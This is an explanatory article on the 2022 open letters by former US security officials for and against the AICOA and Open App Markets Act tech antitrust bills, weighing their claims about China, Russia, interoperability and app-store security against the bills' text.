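# The 2022 letters from former national security officials for and against US tech antitrust bills

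## What would the two bills have done, and why did former security officials write about them?

In 2022 the US Senate considered two bills meant to limit the power of the largest technology companies over the smaller businesses that depend on them. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) dealt with companies that run an online platform, such as a marketplace or a search engine, and also offer their own products on it. The Open App Markets Act (OAMA) dealt with the app stores on Apple's and Google's phones. Each bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate Judiciary Committee by a large majority, but the full Senate did not vote on either. New versions of both were before Congress in 2026.

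A good part of the argument over these competition bills concerned Russia and China. Former security officials, including former director of national intelligence James Clapper and former defense secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, warned in open letters that such rules would weaken American companies and help foreign adversaries. Other security figures, including former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge, called the warning a pretext.

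US antitrust law already forbids a company to monopolize a market, but such cases are hard to prove. According to *The Big Tech Antitrust Bills* (Sykes, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, a plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power and that its conduct harmed competition. If the company offers a justification, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs it. The two bills would also have banned specific practices by the largest platforms.

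### AICOA: rules for the largest platforms

AICOA would have applied only to a "covered platform", defined mainly by size. The version that the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate in March 2022, the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022), required a platform to have at least 50 million monthly users in the United States or 100,000 monthly business users there. (A business user is a company that reaches customers through someone else's platform, such as a seller on Amazon.) The platform also needed either a billion monthly users worldwide or an owner with more than $550 billion in annual US sales or stock-market value. For owners without publicly traded shares, $30 billion in annual earnings replaced the sales and market-value figures. The platform also had to be a "critical trading partner", meaning that it could restrict or materially impede a business user's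 access to its customers or to the tools needed to serve them.

Sykes (2022) writes in *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* that, depending on how courts read that last phrase, the tests might have covered Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp; Google's search engine, YouTube and Android; Amazon's marketplace; Apple's App Store and iPhone operating system; Microsoft Windows and LinkedIn; and TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance controlled. TikTok could qualify through the billion-user test, which the House version of the bill lacked, so the common description of AICOA as a law for American companies alone was not quite right for the Senate text. In a later version, the sponsors changed the tests again, to $175 billion in average annual revenue and a reach of 34 percent of US households or users, according to a fact sheet from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

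The bill listed ten forbidden practices. Three were broad: favoring the platform's own products over those of business users (known as self-preferencing), limiting business users' ability to compete with the platform's products, and applying the terms of service unequally among similar businesses. To win a case on any of these, the government would have to prove that the conduct would materially harm competition. For the other seven, the government would only have to prove the conduct, but the company could avoid liability by showing that it does not materially harm competition. These seven include making good placement on the platform depend on buying the company's other services, and denying business users the hardware and software features that the company's own competing products enjoy. The ban on denying features would require interoperability, the ability of one company's product to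 work with another company's platform, hardware or software.

When a shopper searches Amazon for "phone charger", Amazon ranks chargers from independent sellers alongside chargers of its own brand. Sykes recounts that one of the complaints that led to the bill was that Amazon had ranked its own products above more popular competitors. Under AICOA, Amazon could still sell chargers, but it could not rank them higher than "neutral, fair, and nondiscriminatory" standards would place them, or use an independent seller's nonpublic sales data to support its own competing charger. If Amazon overrode its usual ranking formula to push a competitor down, the case would be fairly simple. But if Amazon's charger is better or cheaper, ranking it first may not be favoritism, and Sykes expected regulators and courts to struggle with such cases.

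A company could also defend any of the ten practices on security grounds. It would have to show that the conduct was narrowly tailored, not a pretext, and reasonably necessary to protect safety, user privacy or the security of the platform. For the seven specific practices, it would also have to show that no less discriminatory means would work. The bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley introduced in October 2021 already contained a very similar defense, and the committee added the provisions on foreign governments. The committee's text excluded any company from the protected class of business users if it was a "clear national security risk" or if the government of China or another foreign adversary controlled it. A 25 percent shareholding counted as control. Platforms would have had no duty to share data or interoperate with anyone on a federal sanctions, export-control or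 security-risk list. Courts could not have interpreted the prohibitions in a way that would likely transfer platform data to the Chinese government.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce the act by suing in federal court. The penalty could reach 15 percent of the company's US revenue for the period of the violation. Klobuchar lowered that ceiling to 10 percent in a May 2022 redraft. A judge could also order the chief executive of a repeat offender to forfeit a year's pay.

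### OAMA: rules for app stores

OAMA was narrower and would have covered any company that owns or controls an app store with more than 50 million US users. Its targets were Apple and Google. The two companies' stores took in $133 billion in 2021 and reportedly supplied a fifth of the operating profits of Apple and of Google's parent, Alphabet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open App Markets Act* (2022).

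When a person subscribed to a $10-a-month music service inside an iPhone app, for example, Apple required the developer to collect the money through Apple's payment system. Before Apple changed its terms, it charged the developer up to 30 percent, or as much as $3. It had also forbidden developers to tell customers about other ways to pay. OAMA would have let the developer use a different payment processor, charge less to people who paid that way, and say so in the app, and it would have barred Apple from punishing the developer for doing so.

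Besides its rules on payments, the bill would have given phone owners the right to install apps and app stores from outside the phone maker's own store (called sideloading), to make them the default, and to hide or delete the apps that came with the phone. This would have changed Apple's business more than Google's, since Android already permitted rival stores, although developers complained that Google made them needlessly hard to install. Apple and Google would also have had to give outside developers the same access to a phone's functions that their own apps have, and to stop using confidential data from other companies' apps to build competing ones.

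Apple objected that sideloading would threaten the security of its phones. The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *Open App Markets Act* (2022), would have let the company warn users of the risks before they installed anything from outside its App Store, remove malicious apps, and take other steps necessary for privacy or security, provided that it treated its own apps the same way and could show that no less discriminatory measure would work. The committee had also lowered the standard of proof for that defense from "clear and convincing" evidence in the first draft to the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not.

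The bill had the same enforcers as AICOA, but it also let a developer injured by a violation sue for three times its losses, unless a foreign state owned or controlled the developer's app.

### From a House investigation to two committee votes

Both bills grew out of an inquiry that the House Judiciary Committee opened in June 2019 into Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Its antitrust subcommittee gathered nearly 1.3 million documents and questioned the four chief executives for almost six hours. The committee's staff report, *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), described each company as a gatekeeper that runs a marketplace while competing in it, and recommended new laws. The inquiry began as bipartisan, but Republicans largely shunned the report, according to Fortune (2020).

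In June 2021 the committee approved six bills. Two were modest and general. One raised the fees for reviewing large mergers, and the other let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they had chosen. The other four applied only to platforms with more than $600 billion in sales or market value, which, according to their drafters, only the four investigated companies had. One of these was the House version of AICOA. Another would have made the companies open their services to rivals and let users take their data elsewhere. A third would have barred them from buying competitors. The harshest, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, would have forbidden them to own certain lines of business, so that Amazon, for instance, could not both run its marketplace and sell its own brands there. The committee narrowly approved AICOA, by 24–20, and the Ending Platform Monopolies Act,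 by 21–20, according to Clifford Chance's *House Judiciary Committee Passes Six Antitrust Bills Targeting Tech Platforms* (2021). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced OAMA separately that August.

The Senate committee was far less divided. It approved AICOA by 16 votes to 6 on January 20, 2022, with five Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CNBC's *Senate committee votes to advance major tech antitrust bill* (2022). Two weeks later it approved OAMA by 20 to 2.

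A committee vote only makes a bill eligible for debate on the floor. The Senate majority leader, then the Democrat Chuck Schumer, chooses which bills get debated, and any bill not debated by the end of the two-year Congress dies. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to close debate before a final vote. With the Senate split 50–50, the bills needed at least ten Republicans even if every Democrat was in favor. Opponents could therefore stop the bills by making the leaders of either party doubt that a vote was worth holding.

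### The letter of September 2021

Lawmakers raised the issue of foreign competitors as soon as the House bills appeared. After the committee session of June 2021, five California members, three Democrats and two Republicans, issued a list of complaints that included "Why are foreign firms not covered?"

On September 15, 2021, twelve former security officials made the same point in much graver terms in a letter to the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, and the Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy. Besides Panetta, they included two former directors of national intelligence, Dan Coats and John Negroponte, the former acting CIA director Michael Morell, the former White House homeland security adviser Frances Townsend, and James Winnefeld, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. David Cicilline, the Democrat who led the antitrust subcommittee, was seeking a House vote that fall. Axios, which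 first obtained the letter, reported in *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* that several signatories had joined the boards of organizations with funding or work from technology companies.

The officials argued that China supports "national champion" companies as a matter of state policy, while the House bills would restrict a handful of American companies and place no similar limits on Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. They warned that the American companies would then have less to spend on research, that the Chinese companies would take their place in the United States and abroad, and that the Chinese government might obtain sensitive American data and intellectual property. They wanted Congress to commission a study of the consequences first, not to drop the bills for good. The Hill's *Former national security officials warn antitrust bills could help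 China* quotes their call for "more deliberate analysis".

The House bills would in practice have applied to four American companies because of their thresholds for size and American users, not because they exempted foreign companies. The letter also didn't mention Beijing's actions against the same Chinese champions. Axios pointed out that the Financial Times had reported that week that Chinese regulators wanted to break up Alipay, the payments app that grew out of Alibaba.

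The bigger difficulty is that the letter's sharpest warnings concerned forced break-ups and bans on acquisitions, which were in other bills in the House package but not in AICOA or OAMA. Industry groups nonetheless used the letter against both. On the day it appeared, the Disruptive Competition Project, a site that the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) runs, quoted it in *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021), an article that also attacked OAMA. The article also objected that the House bills would not let an American platform refuse to interoperate with a company that a foreign adversary controls. The Senate committee later made additions to AICOA that met this objection almost point for point. When that committee took up AICOA in January 2022, Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, raised national security risks. Another industry group, TechNet, supported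 her by citing the September letter as a warning about "this bill", although Klobuchar and Grassley had introduced the Senate bill a month after the officials wrote.

By the spring former officials were arguing in public on both sides, as the Washington Examiner's *National security bigwigs split over bills targeting Amazon, Apple, and Google* (2022) reported. The main texts of the dispute include:

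- September 15, 2021: twelve former officials, including Coats and Panetta, to Pelosi and McCarthy. Against the House bills.
- January 2022: Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, to readers of The Dispatch. Against AICOA.
- Early February 2022: Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, to the Senate Judiciary Committee. For OAMA.
- April 18, 2022: Clapper, Panetta, Morell, Townsend and three others, in an open letter. Against.
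- June 14, 2022: Robert O'Brien, John Ratcliffe and eleven others, mostly former Trump administration officials, to Republican leaders in Congress. Against.

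## Why did Clapper, Panetta and others say the bills would help Russia and China?

### The April 2022 letter

Seven former officials published the April 2022 letter less than two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and they based their argument on the war. *Open Letter from Former Defense, Intelligence, Homeland Security, and Cyber Officials* (Clapper, Harman, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) began with what American platforms were doing for Ukraine. The platforms were carrying evidence of the killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, while the Russian government called the reports "fake news" and blocked American platforms in Russia. The companies were also helping the US government and its allies detect cyberattacks from Russia and Belarus. The signatories included Clapper, Panetta, former homeland security secretary Jeh Johnson and former National Security Agency (NSA) director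 Michael Rogers. Panetta, Morell and Townsend had also signed the September 2021 letter.

The officials then argued that Congress was about to weaken these companies by accident. Bills in both chambers would require "non-discriminatory access" for all business users, a term they considered broad enough to include foreign rivals. They wrote that this would give foreign adversaries a way into American companies' software and hardware, which could lead to cyberattacks, misinformation, and the theft of intellectual property and Americans' data. They also argued that other provisions would make it harder for the companies to build security tools into phones and for platforms to screen out malicious apps.

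They therefore asked the armed services, intelligence and homeland security committees of both chambers to review any such legislation. As a warning, they cited the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Union's law imposing similar duties on large platforms. European lawmakers, they wrote, had gone ahead without a security assessment even though the Biden administration had repeatedly raised concerns, including about cybersecurity.

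The officials' letter mentioned Russia more than a dozen times and China three times. It named neither AICOA nor OAMA, but it used AICOA's term "business user," so readers in Congress could tell which bill the officials had in mind. The officials asked for a review by three more committees in each chamber rather than for the bills' defeat, but that review would have taken time the bills did not have, since the Congress would end in January 2023.

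The officials wrote in much more detail about what the companies had done for Ukraine than about how the bills would stop them from doing it, which they covered in only a few sentences without citing any particular provision.

### The June 2022 letter

The June 2022 letter was more partisan. In *Maintaining America's Technology Edge Over China*, O'Brien, Kudlow, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2022) wrote to Mitch McConnell and Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leaders in the Senate and House, and opposed both AICOA and OAMA by name. Robert O'Brien had been President Trump's national security adviser, Larry Kudlow his chief economic adviser, and John Ratcliffe his director of national intelligence.

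They saw China as the main danger, and mostly an economic one. They argued that the bills would put American companies at a structural disadvantage, and that a weaker industry would do less research in artificial intelligence, quantum computing, 5G networks, chipmaking and space exploration. China, which they said had committed $1.4 trillion to its own technology drive by 2025, would then quickly overtake the United States. They also repeated the April warning about access, adding that Iran, North Korea and criminal hackers might exploit it too.

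Many Republicans wanted to punish the technology companies for removing conservative posts, and the signatories conceded that the complaint was legitimate. But they suggested that the market might already be correcting the problem, and gave Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter as an example. They also offered Congress eight recommendations, including:

- Examine the problems that the technology companies cause, and write narrower laws to deal with them.
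- Restrict or, if justified, ban Chinese competitors such as ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent, as India had done with many Chinese companies.
- Assess how new laws would affect cybersecurity and privacy as well as competition.
- Spend more on research and on science education, and protect the results from Chinese theft.
- Reward companies for moving factories back to the United States, and keep taxes and regulation low.

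Most of these proposals are compatible with AICOA. For example, Congress could ban a Chinese app and also stop Amazon from favoring its own chargers. Only the call for narrower laws is an alternative to the bill, and the signatories did not say what those laws should contain.

The argument about research may be right, but the signatories did not estimate how much revenue the companies would lose or how much they would cut research spending. Their European evidence is even weaker. They cited the EU's new rules as a warning and wrote that Europe was "more exposed than ever" to hostile cyber activity. But the platforms did not have to comply with the DMA until March 2024, so its requirements cannot have made Europe less secure by June 2022.

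### Gerstell and Clapper on cybersecurity

Two of the former officials' articles dealt more closely with cybersecurity. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote in *Before we regulate Big Tech*, an article that The Hill published on May 19, 2022, that both bills "could in fact increase cybersecurity risks" because the companies would have to redesign their systems to give business users, possibly including foreign ones, more open access to proprietary software. He thought the timing was bad because President Biden had warned in March that Russia was exploring options for cyberattacks, and American schools and hospitals were already suffering data thefts and ransomware attacks.

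Six days later Klobuchar released a redraft of AICOA, partly to meet objections of this sort. It did not satisfy Clapper, who by then was a consultant to CCIA. In Defense One's *Proposed Tech-Industry Legislation Would Hurt National Security*, Clapper made three objections:

- The redraft would still give outsiders "unfettered" access to American hardware and software.
- It could force companies to break apart the built-in tools that screen for spyware and malware, such as spam filters and authentication services.
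- It would require companies to let every application, including foreign ones, interoperate with their platforms unless this would cause a "significant cybersecurity risk", and it did not define "significant". A company might hesitate to block a known threat for fear that a court would consider it too small.

Clapper proposed a "time-out" during which a task force of security experts would put the bill through a "stress test" and report to Congress, followed by a public hearing. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute also criticized the redrafted bill, calling the changes "merely tactical rather than substantive" in *The Revised American Innovation and Choice Online Act is Still Fundamentally Flawed* (2022).

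### What the bill's text let companies refuse

The most alarming claim in these letters and articles was that an American platform would have to admit companies working for a hostile government. But the committee's text of AICOA, which the U.S. Senate published nearly seven weeks before the April letter, already excluded any company that is "a clear national security risk" or "controlled by the Government of the People's Republic of China." The officials were right that "business user" included foreign rivals, since a German or Indian company could qualify. But in the same sentence they extended the claim to adversaries, and they did not mention the exclusion.

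The access was also not "unfettered". Besides the exemption for companies on federal risk lists and the bar on any reading that "would likely result in data" reaching a foreign adversary, the text had limits that applied to every outsider. A platform would not have to "divulge or license any intellectual property", including trade secrets, and it could ask users for consent before sharing their personal information.

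Klobuchar's redraft, the U.S. Senate amendment of May 25, kept all these limits and changed the rest of the security provisions.

| | Committee text, March 2022 | Klobuchar's redraft, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to interoperate | Equal access to features that the platform's own competing products use | The same, "except where such access would lead to a significant cybersecurity risk" |
| Security defense for the three broad bans | Conduct must be "narrowly tailored, nonpretextual, and reasonably necessary" | Conduct must be "reasonably tailored and reasonably necessary", with no "materially less discriminatory means" available |
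| Security defense for the seven specific bans | As for the broad bans, and no less discriminatory means may be available | The same as for the broad bans |
| Who must prove the defense | The company, on a more-likely-than-not standard | The same |

For the seven specific bans, which include the duty to interoperate, the redraft clearly made the defense easier. A company no longer had to show that its measure was the least discriminatory option, only that no alternative was materially less discriminatory. It also no longer had to prove separately that its security reason was not a pretext. For the three broad bans, the change was mixed, because the committee's text had not required companies to rule out less discriminatory means.

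Sykes reports that supporters thought it fair to make the company prove its defense because a company knows more about its own products than a regulator does. But Klobuchar put the new cybersecurity exception in the ban itself rather than in the list of defenses, and the redraft does not specify who would have to prove that a risk was significant.

### One refused app, three developers

Suppose Apple rejects a photo-storage app that would compete with its own. Apple's reviewers have noticed that the app sends users' contact lists to a server they cannot identify. If the government sued Apple for denying the developer access to the iPhone, the outcome would depend on who the developer is.

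If the Chinese government owns 30 percent of the developer, Apple can refuse it under both versions without needing a security reason. A 25 percent stake counts as control, and a state-controlled developer is not a business user.

**A privately owned Chinese developer under no sanctions** is probably a business user. Apple could argue that the developer is a "clear national security risk", but neither version defines that phrase or names an agency to decide. Apple could also argue that the Chinese government exercises "substantial control" over the company, which would exclude it whatever the size of the government's stake. Michael Ellis and Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported the reforms and dismissed the security warnings. Yet their paper *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (2022) says that companies like Alibaba and Tencent take direction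 from the Chinese Communist Party. A court that agreed might well exclude those companies, but government control would be harder to show for a small maker of photo apps.

If these arguments failed, Apple could try to show that the refusal did not materially harm competition, perhaps because dozens of other photo apps remain in the store. Otherwise it would need the security defense. Under the committee's text, the government could reply that Apple should have asked the developer to stop the app from transferring contacts, which would have protected users without excluding a competitor. Under the redraft, Apple would win if the transfer created a significant cybersecurity risk. If the risk was smaller, Apple could still win by showing that the refusal was reasonable and that no materially less discriminatory step would have worked.

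The British developer is plainly a business user, and Apple would need the same defenses. If Apple had real evidence about the server, it would have a fair chance under the committee's text and a better one under the redraft. But the security defense should fail under either version if Apple actually refused in order to protect its own photo service, which is the kind of refusal the sponsors wanted to stop.

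The officials' warning is strongest for the private Chinese company, because AICOA would have treated it much like the British one. Apple could have refused the company because of what its app does, but not simply because it is Chinese. That matters if Beijing can compel any company in China to hand over data, whoever owns it. But the company could not have sued Apple for itself under AICOA, and would have had to persuade a government enforcer to take up its case. The warning applies more to OAMA, which would have let a private Chinese developer sue for itself.

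The sponsors later closed much of this gap. The U.S. Senate bill of 2026 also excludes companies "organized under the laws of" China or another foreign adversary, so a private company incorporated in China would have no rights under it, though a Chinese-owned company incorporated in Singapore still might. But the bill makes the security defense harder to use. To refuse an app on security grounds, even a British one, Apple would need "clear and convincing evidence" and records from the time of its decision that describe the risk.

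### Which objections survived the revision?

Clapper's complaint about the word "significant" is only partly right. Before the redraft, the duty to interoperate had no cybersecurity exception, so the new phrase, though vague, gave companies another ground for refusing. A company that faced a smaller risk could still use the general security defense, which has no such threshold. But it would have to prove that defense in court or face a large penalty, so a cautious legal department might let a doubtful app through.

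Google argued in *How Congress' anti-tech bill undermines security* that even pausing to consider the law would leave millions of users vulnerable for "precious minutes". This seems exaggerated. The bill forbade companies to "unreasonably delay" access, which suggests a store could hold an app for a reasonable time while it investigated. Before the case was over, a court could order the company to admit the app for up to 120 days, but only if the order was in the public interest. The company could raise its security concerns at that stage. The redraft also required the government to bring stronger evidence to get such an order.

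Google's point about hidden ownership is more serious. The exclusion for state-controlled companies helps only if the platform knows who controls the developer, and hostile governments often work through shell companies or hacked legitimate companies, which can take a long time to trace. The redraft did not address this. A platform could still block such a company for suspicious behavior, but it would have to rely on the security defense or the new exception, as with any other developer.

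The objection about built-in security tools also holds in part. Google explained that it protects users with several layers of security, including spam filters, malware scans and password alerts, and that other companies sell competing versions of some of these. A court might therefore treat a built-in filter as a way of favoring Google's own product. Ellis and Frederick reply that the bills would allow any security measure that applies equally to everyone. This answers the objection well for malware scans of every app in a store, but less well for a phone feature that Apple reserves for its own apps on security grounds, because that measure is meant to give apps unequal access.

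The defense itself was also a problem. As Sykes recounts, critics noted that security teams deliberately use overlapping protections so that one catches what another misses. If a company must show that nothing materially less discriminatory would work, the government can argue that one of those layers was unnecessary. The redraft softened this test but kept it. However, the bill did not order any company to dismantle its security tools, and the government would first have to prove material harm to competition to enforce the broad ban on self-preferencing.

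The April letter's warning about disinformation rests on a different provision, the ban on applying terms of service unequally among similar businesses. A platform might remove a website for spreading Russian propaganda but leave a similar site up. The exclusion for foreign adversaries should protect the platform if the Russian government controls the removed site, but might not if a private owner merely repeats Moscow's claims. The government would still have to prove that the removal materially harmed competition, and several commentators thought courts were unlikely to find that it had. But Sykes considered the question open, and Senator Ted Cruz supported AICOA partly because he expected it to restrain what he called censorship.

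The redraft left this ban unchanged. An explicit exemption for content moderation might have settled the matter, but the House Judiciary Committee had rejected one for its own version of the bill in June 2021. Some members thought it unnecessary, and others feared that platforms would use it to discriminate against conservatives.

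## Which security figures backed the bills, and who was paying each side?

Far fewer former security officials publicly supported the bills than opposed them. The best known of these supporters were Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, and Janet Napolitano, who held the same post under President Obama. An opinion article in The Daily Beast from the summer of 2022 also listed Wesley Clark, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe. The journalist Greenwald reports in *Former Intelligence Officials, Citing Russia, Say Big Tech Monopoly Power is Vital* that Clark called it a "myth" that the companies' power protects the country.

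The opponents' three letters carried 32 signatures, some of them from people who signed two letters. The supporters wrote at least one joint letter. Ridge said in May 2022 that he had recently written to Congress with a group of cybersecurity experts and former officials. The Daily Beast quotes what appears to be the same letter, in which Ridge and Napolitano said the companies' self-preferencing practices "run directly counter to improving the security of apps in their marketplaces". Otherwise, the supporters made their case mainly through articles, interviews and advocacy groups' letters.

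Some officials still in government were also sympathetic. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2021 that American technology leadership had to be built "on competition, not on concentration" (Laskai and Foster 2024). He was speaking about competition in general, not either bill, but the administration later endorsed AICOA.

### Ridge's case for opening the app stores

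The Washington Examiner reported in April 2022 that Ridge and Napolitano argued the platforms had security flaws because they faced too little competition. In the same article, O'Brien said Congress needed "much more narrowly tailored solutions". Ridge replied that OAMA was such a solution, and that the security claims against it were "simply a pretext" for keeping control of a growing market.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The April 2022 letter mainly concerned AICOA, while Ridge defended OAMA and wrote mostly about malware and fees.

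Ridge's fullest statement was a May 4 article in the Philadelphia Inquirer, *App store owners push security claims to stifle competition*. He argued that the iPhone's operating system and built-in features, such as encryption, already protect its users, so they do not depend on Apple's review of new apps. He pointed to the Mac, which shares the iPhone's core engineering and whose owners safely download Google Chrome or Microsoft Office from the developers' own websites.

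Ridge also said, mistakenly, that Apple expressed no similar concern about the Mac. A year earlier Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had testified in Epic Games's lawsuit that the Mac had more malware than Apple found acceptable. Federighi was defending Apple's control of the iPhone at the time, so he had an interest in making that argument. Still, the Mac shows only that millions of people can use a more open system and accept its risks, not that the iPhone would be just as secure if it were opened.

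His argument about payments is stronger. Apple said payments outside its system would be risky, yet it already let Amazon, Uber and Airbnb use other payment processors in their iPhone apps. If customers can safely pay for a ride that way, it is hard to see why paying for a music subscription would be more dangerous.

Ridge concluded from all this that the "true reason" for the restrictions was the 30 percent fee. Apple did have a financial motive, but that alone does not make the security reason false, because a rule can both earn a company money and keep out malware.

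### Are the companies national champions?

The advocacy groups had started earlier, by opposing the September 2021 letter. On October 12, 2021, the American Economic Liberties Project (2021), which campaigns against monopolies, and four other progressive groups wrote to Pelosi and McCarthy. Two conservative groups, the Internet Accountability Project and the American Principles Project, also wrote to House leaders that month and urged them to pass all six House bills, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Conservative Tech Groups Slam Ex-Intelligence Officials For Defending Monopolies*.

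The progressive groups overstated the former officials' position. They wrote that the officials wanted the government to protect monopolies as "state-supported national champions", but the officials had asked for a study first.

Both letters argued that the companies serve their shareholders, which often means pleasing Beijing. Amazon had bought 1,500 cameras from Dahua, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had blacklisted for helping the Chinese government monitor Uyghurs. Google had worked on a censored search engine for China until employees and human rights groups objected. The conservative groups added that China needed to control only "one key input" to make a large company look after Chinese interests.

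Ellis and Frederick made the same case at much greater length in their Heritage Foundation paper of October 2022. They wrote that Apple assembled nearly every iPhone in China and earned almost a fifth of its revenue there. In 2017 it had agreed to move Chinese users' iCloud messages, photos and contacts, along with the encryption keys, to servers in China, where a state-owned company owned the data. Meanwhile, Apple had refused to help the FBI after the 2015 San Bernardino attack, and Google had declined in 2018 to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program.

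The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposed the bills, answered the progressive groups in February 2022. In its *Open Letter to Speaker Pelosi and Minority Leader McCarthy*, Julie Carlson wrote that small companies are no more patriotic than large ones. Any American business that wants Chinese customers has to keep Chinese leaders happy. In 2018, for example, the Chinese government took down the websites of Marriott and Delta Air Lines because they had treated Taiwan and Hong Kong as independent countries, and restored the sites only after the companies apologized.

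The examples from China make it hard to see Apple or Google as an arm of American policy. But they are a much weaker argument for the two bills, neither of which would have moved an iPhone factory or brought data back from China. Ellis and Frederick seem to have recognized this, because they recommended separate laws for that purpose, including a ban on joint ventures with Chinese state-owned companies.

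### Would more competition produce more research?

Carlson's main argument was that it was absurd to accuse the largest tech companies of holding back innovation when they spent so much on research. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft together spent $128 billion on research and development in 2020. That was more than the combined spending of all Japanese companies in an EU survey of the world's 2,500 largest corporate research budgets, and over a third of all Chinese research spending, public and private.

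Ellis and Frederick replied that a large budget doesn't guarantee useful inventions. They cited the economist Kenneth Arrow, who explained in 1962 that a dominant company gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the product replaces some of the company's existing sales. In the 1930s, for instance, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories built a telephone answering machine. AT&T's managers suppressed it for more than 20 years because they feared people would make fewer calls.

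According to Carlson, the effect of competition depends on how close the rivals are. When two companies are closely matched, more competition pushes each to innovate to get ahead of the other. When one company is far ahead, more competition reduces the profits a follower could expect from catching up, so it may try less hard. Carlson suggested that American industries "may more closely resemble" the second situation, but did not show that this was true of app stores or online marketplaces.

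Under AICOA, a seller of phone chargers would have had more reason to improve its product, since Amazon could no longer unfairly rank its own charger above the seller's. Amazon would have earned less from its own brand and might have spent less on research. Neither side estimated the size of either effect, and the net effect could be positive or negative.

Ellis and Frederick praised newer companies such as Anduril, Shield AI, SpaceX and Palantir as the real innovators in national security, but these examples gave their argument little support. The companies do not need Amazon's search results or Apple's App Store to find customers, and they grew while the technology giants were at their most powerful.

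The progressive groups blamed Facebook for TikTok's success, arguing that Facebook had killed Vine, an American video app, and left the market open. They left out that Twitter owned Vine and chose to close it. Carlson, by contrast, predicted that weakening Facebook would send its users to TikTok or WeChat.

### Does concentration pool risk?

The progressive groups also argued that monopolies "pool risk" because a few companies hold so much data that Chinese and Russian spies know exactly whom to attack, and one successful attack can harm many people. Carlson answered that hackers attack everyone. The largest attacks of the previous year had hit a petroleum pipeline, a meatpacker and a basketball team, and Microsoft was the only technology company among the 15 biggest victims.

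This does not really answer the objection, which is about how much damage a single breach can do as well as how often breaches happen. But the objection has little to do with AICOA, because Amazon would have kept all its customers and their data under the bill and remained just as attractive a target. The point about pooled risk is an argument for the break-up bills in the House package.

OAMA would have spread the risk somewhat, because several companies could have screened iPhone apps instead of one. The technical experts disagreed about whether that would make phones safer.

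### Schneier and Apple on app stores

In January 2022 Apple wrote to senators that the bills would let harmful software past its reviewers, who check every app and update. According to MacRumors' *U.S. Bills Allowing Sideloading Would Cause Consumers to Be Hit With 'Malware'* (2022), Apple cited a study that found 98 percent less malware on its mobile devices than on Android ones. Apple also complained that new protections would have to be "necessary" and "narrowly tailored", a test it called "nearly insurmountable".

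Schneier disputed both points in *Letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee on App Stores*. He argued that the bills would still allow even-handed protections, as Ellis and Frederick later did. For example, Apple's App Tracking Transparency, which stops every app from collecting certain personal information until the user consents, would remain legal. He also argued that more choice of app stores would not cause a wave of malware, because the stores' monopoly was not what kept phones safe.

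Schneier also wrote that OAMA did not require Apple to allow sideloading at all, but he used "sideloading" more narrowly than usual, to mean only installing apps that no store has checked. The bill would have required Apple to let users install "third party apps or app stores" by means other than its own App Store. If "or" let Apple choose between the two, Apple could have admitted rival stores and still blocked unchecked apps. If the choice belonged to users, Apple would have had to permit both, subject to the bill's security defense.

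The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital rights group whose website Russian state hackers had once imitated, also supported both bills. It accused Apple of confusing its own rules against competitors with good security practice.

In the spring of 2022, nearly two dozen former national security officials, led by Paul Rosenzweig, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, filed a brief supporting Apple in the Epic case. KTVZ's *Former top national security officials side with Apple* reported that they told the appeals court that admitting outside apps and stores "necessarily increases the risk of malware". In October 2025, a group of former officials and scholars made a similar argument to the Supreme Court on Google's behalf, according to Foretek's *National Security Vets, App-Devs Back Google In Epic Fight* (2025).

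Sideloading is only one possible explanation for Apple's 98 percent figure, because Android phones also come from many manufacturers and many run old software.

Apple's review does not catch everything either. In July 2025 Senators Eric Schmitt and Elizabeth Warren complained that Apple's and Google's app stores both offered free virtual private network (VPN) apps whose Chinese owners had ties to the People's Liberation Army. VPNs are supposed to keep a user's internet traffic private, but the Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Senator Schmitt, Colleagues Call on Apple, Google to Remove Chinese-Owned VPNs* (2025) said that these apps gave Beijing access to the private information of millions of Americans. The former officials had associated this danger with opening the stores, but it arose while Apple and Google still controlled them.

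A filter that misses some dangerous apps may still stop many others. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Antitrust Bill a Threat to Consumers’ Security and Paychecks* made this objection to Schneier, arguing that existing threats did not justify adding more.

Ellis and Frederick answered that cautious users could stay with Apple's store. Most of them probably could, but if a developer moved a popular game from Apple's store exclusively to its own, players would have to trust the new store or give up the game.

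### What happened in Europe

The European Union has applied rules similar to OAMA's under the DMA since March 2024. American trade groups say this has gone very badly, and they have cited it in opposing the App Store Freedom Act, a House bill that resembles OAMA. CCIA's *Coalition Letter Regarding H.R. 3209 App Store Freedom Act* (2026) called the results "catastrophic for user security and privacy", and its signatories repeated the phrase in another letter that July. NetChoice, also a trade group, wrote that researchers, regulators and cybersecurity agencies had all seen a rise in malware and fake banking apps arriving through the newly opened channels.

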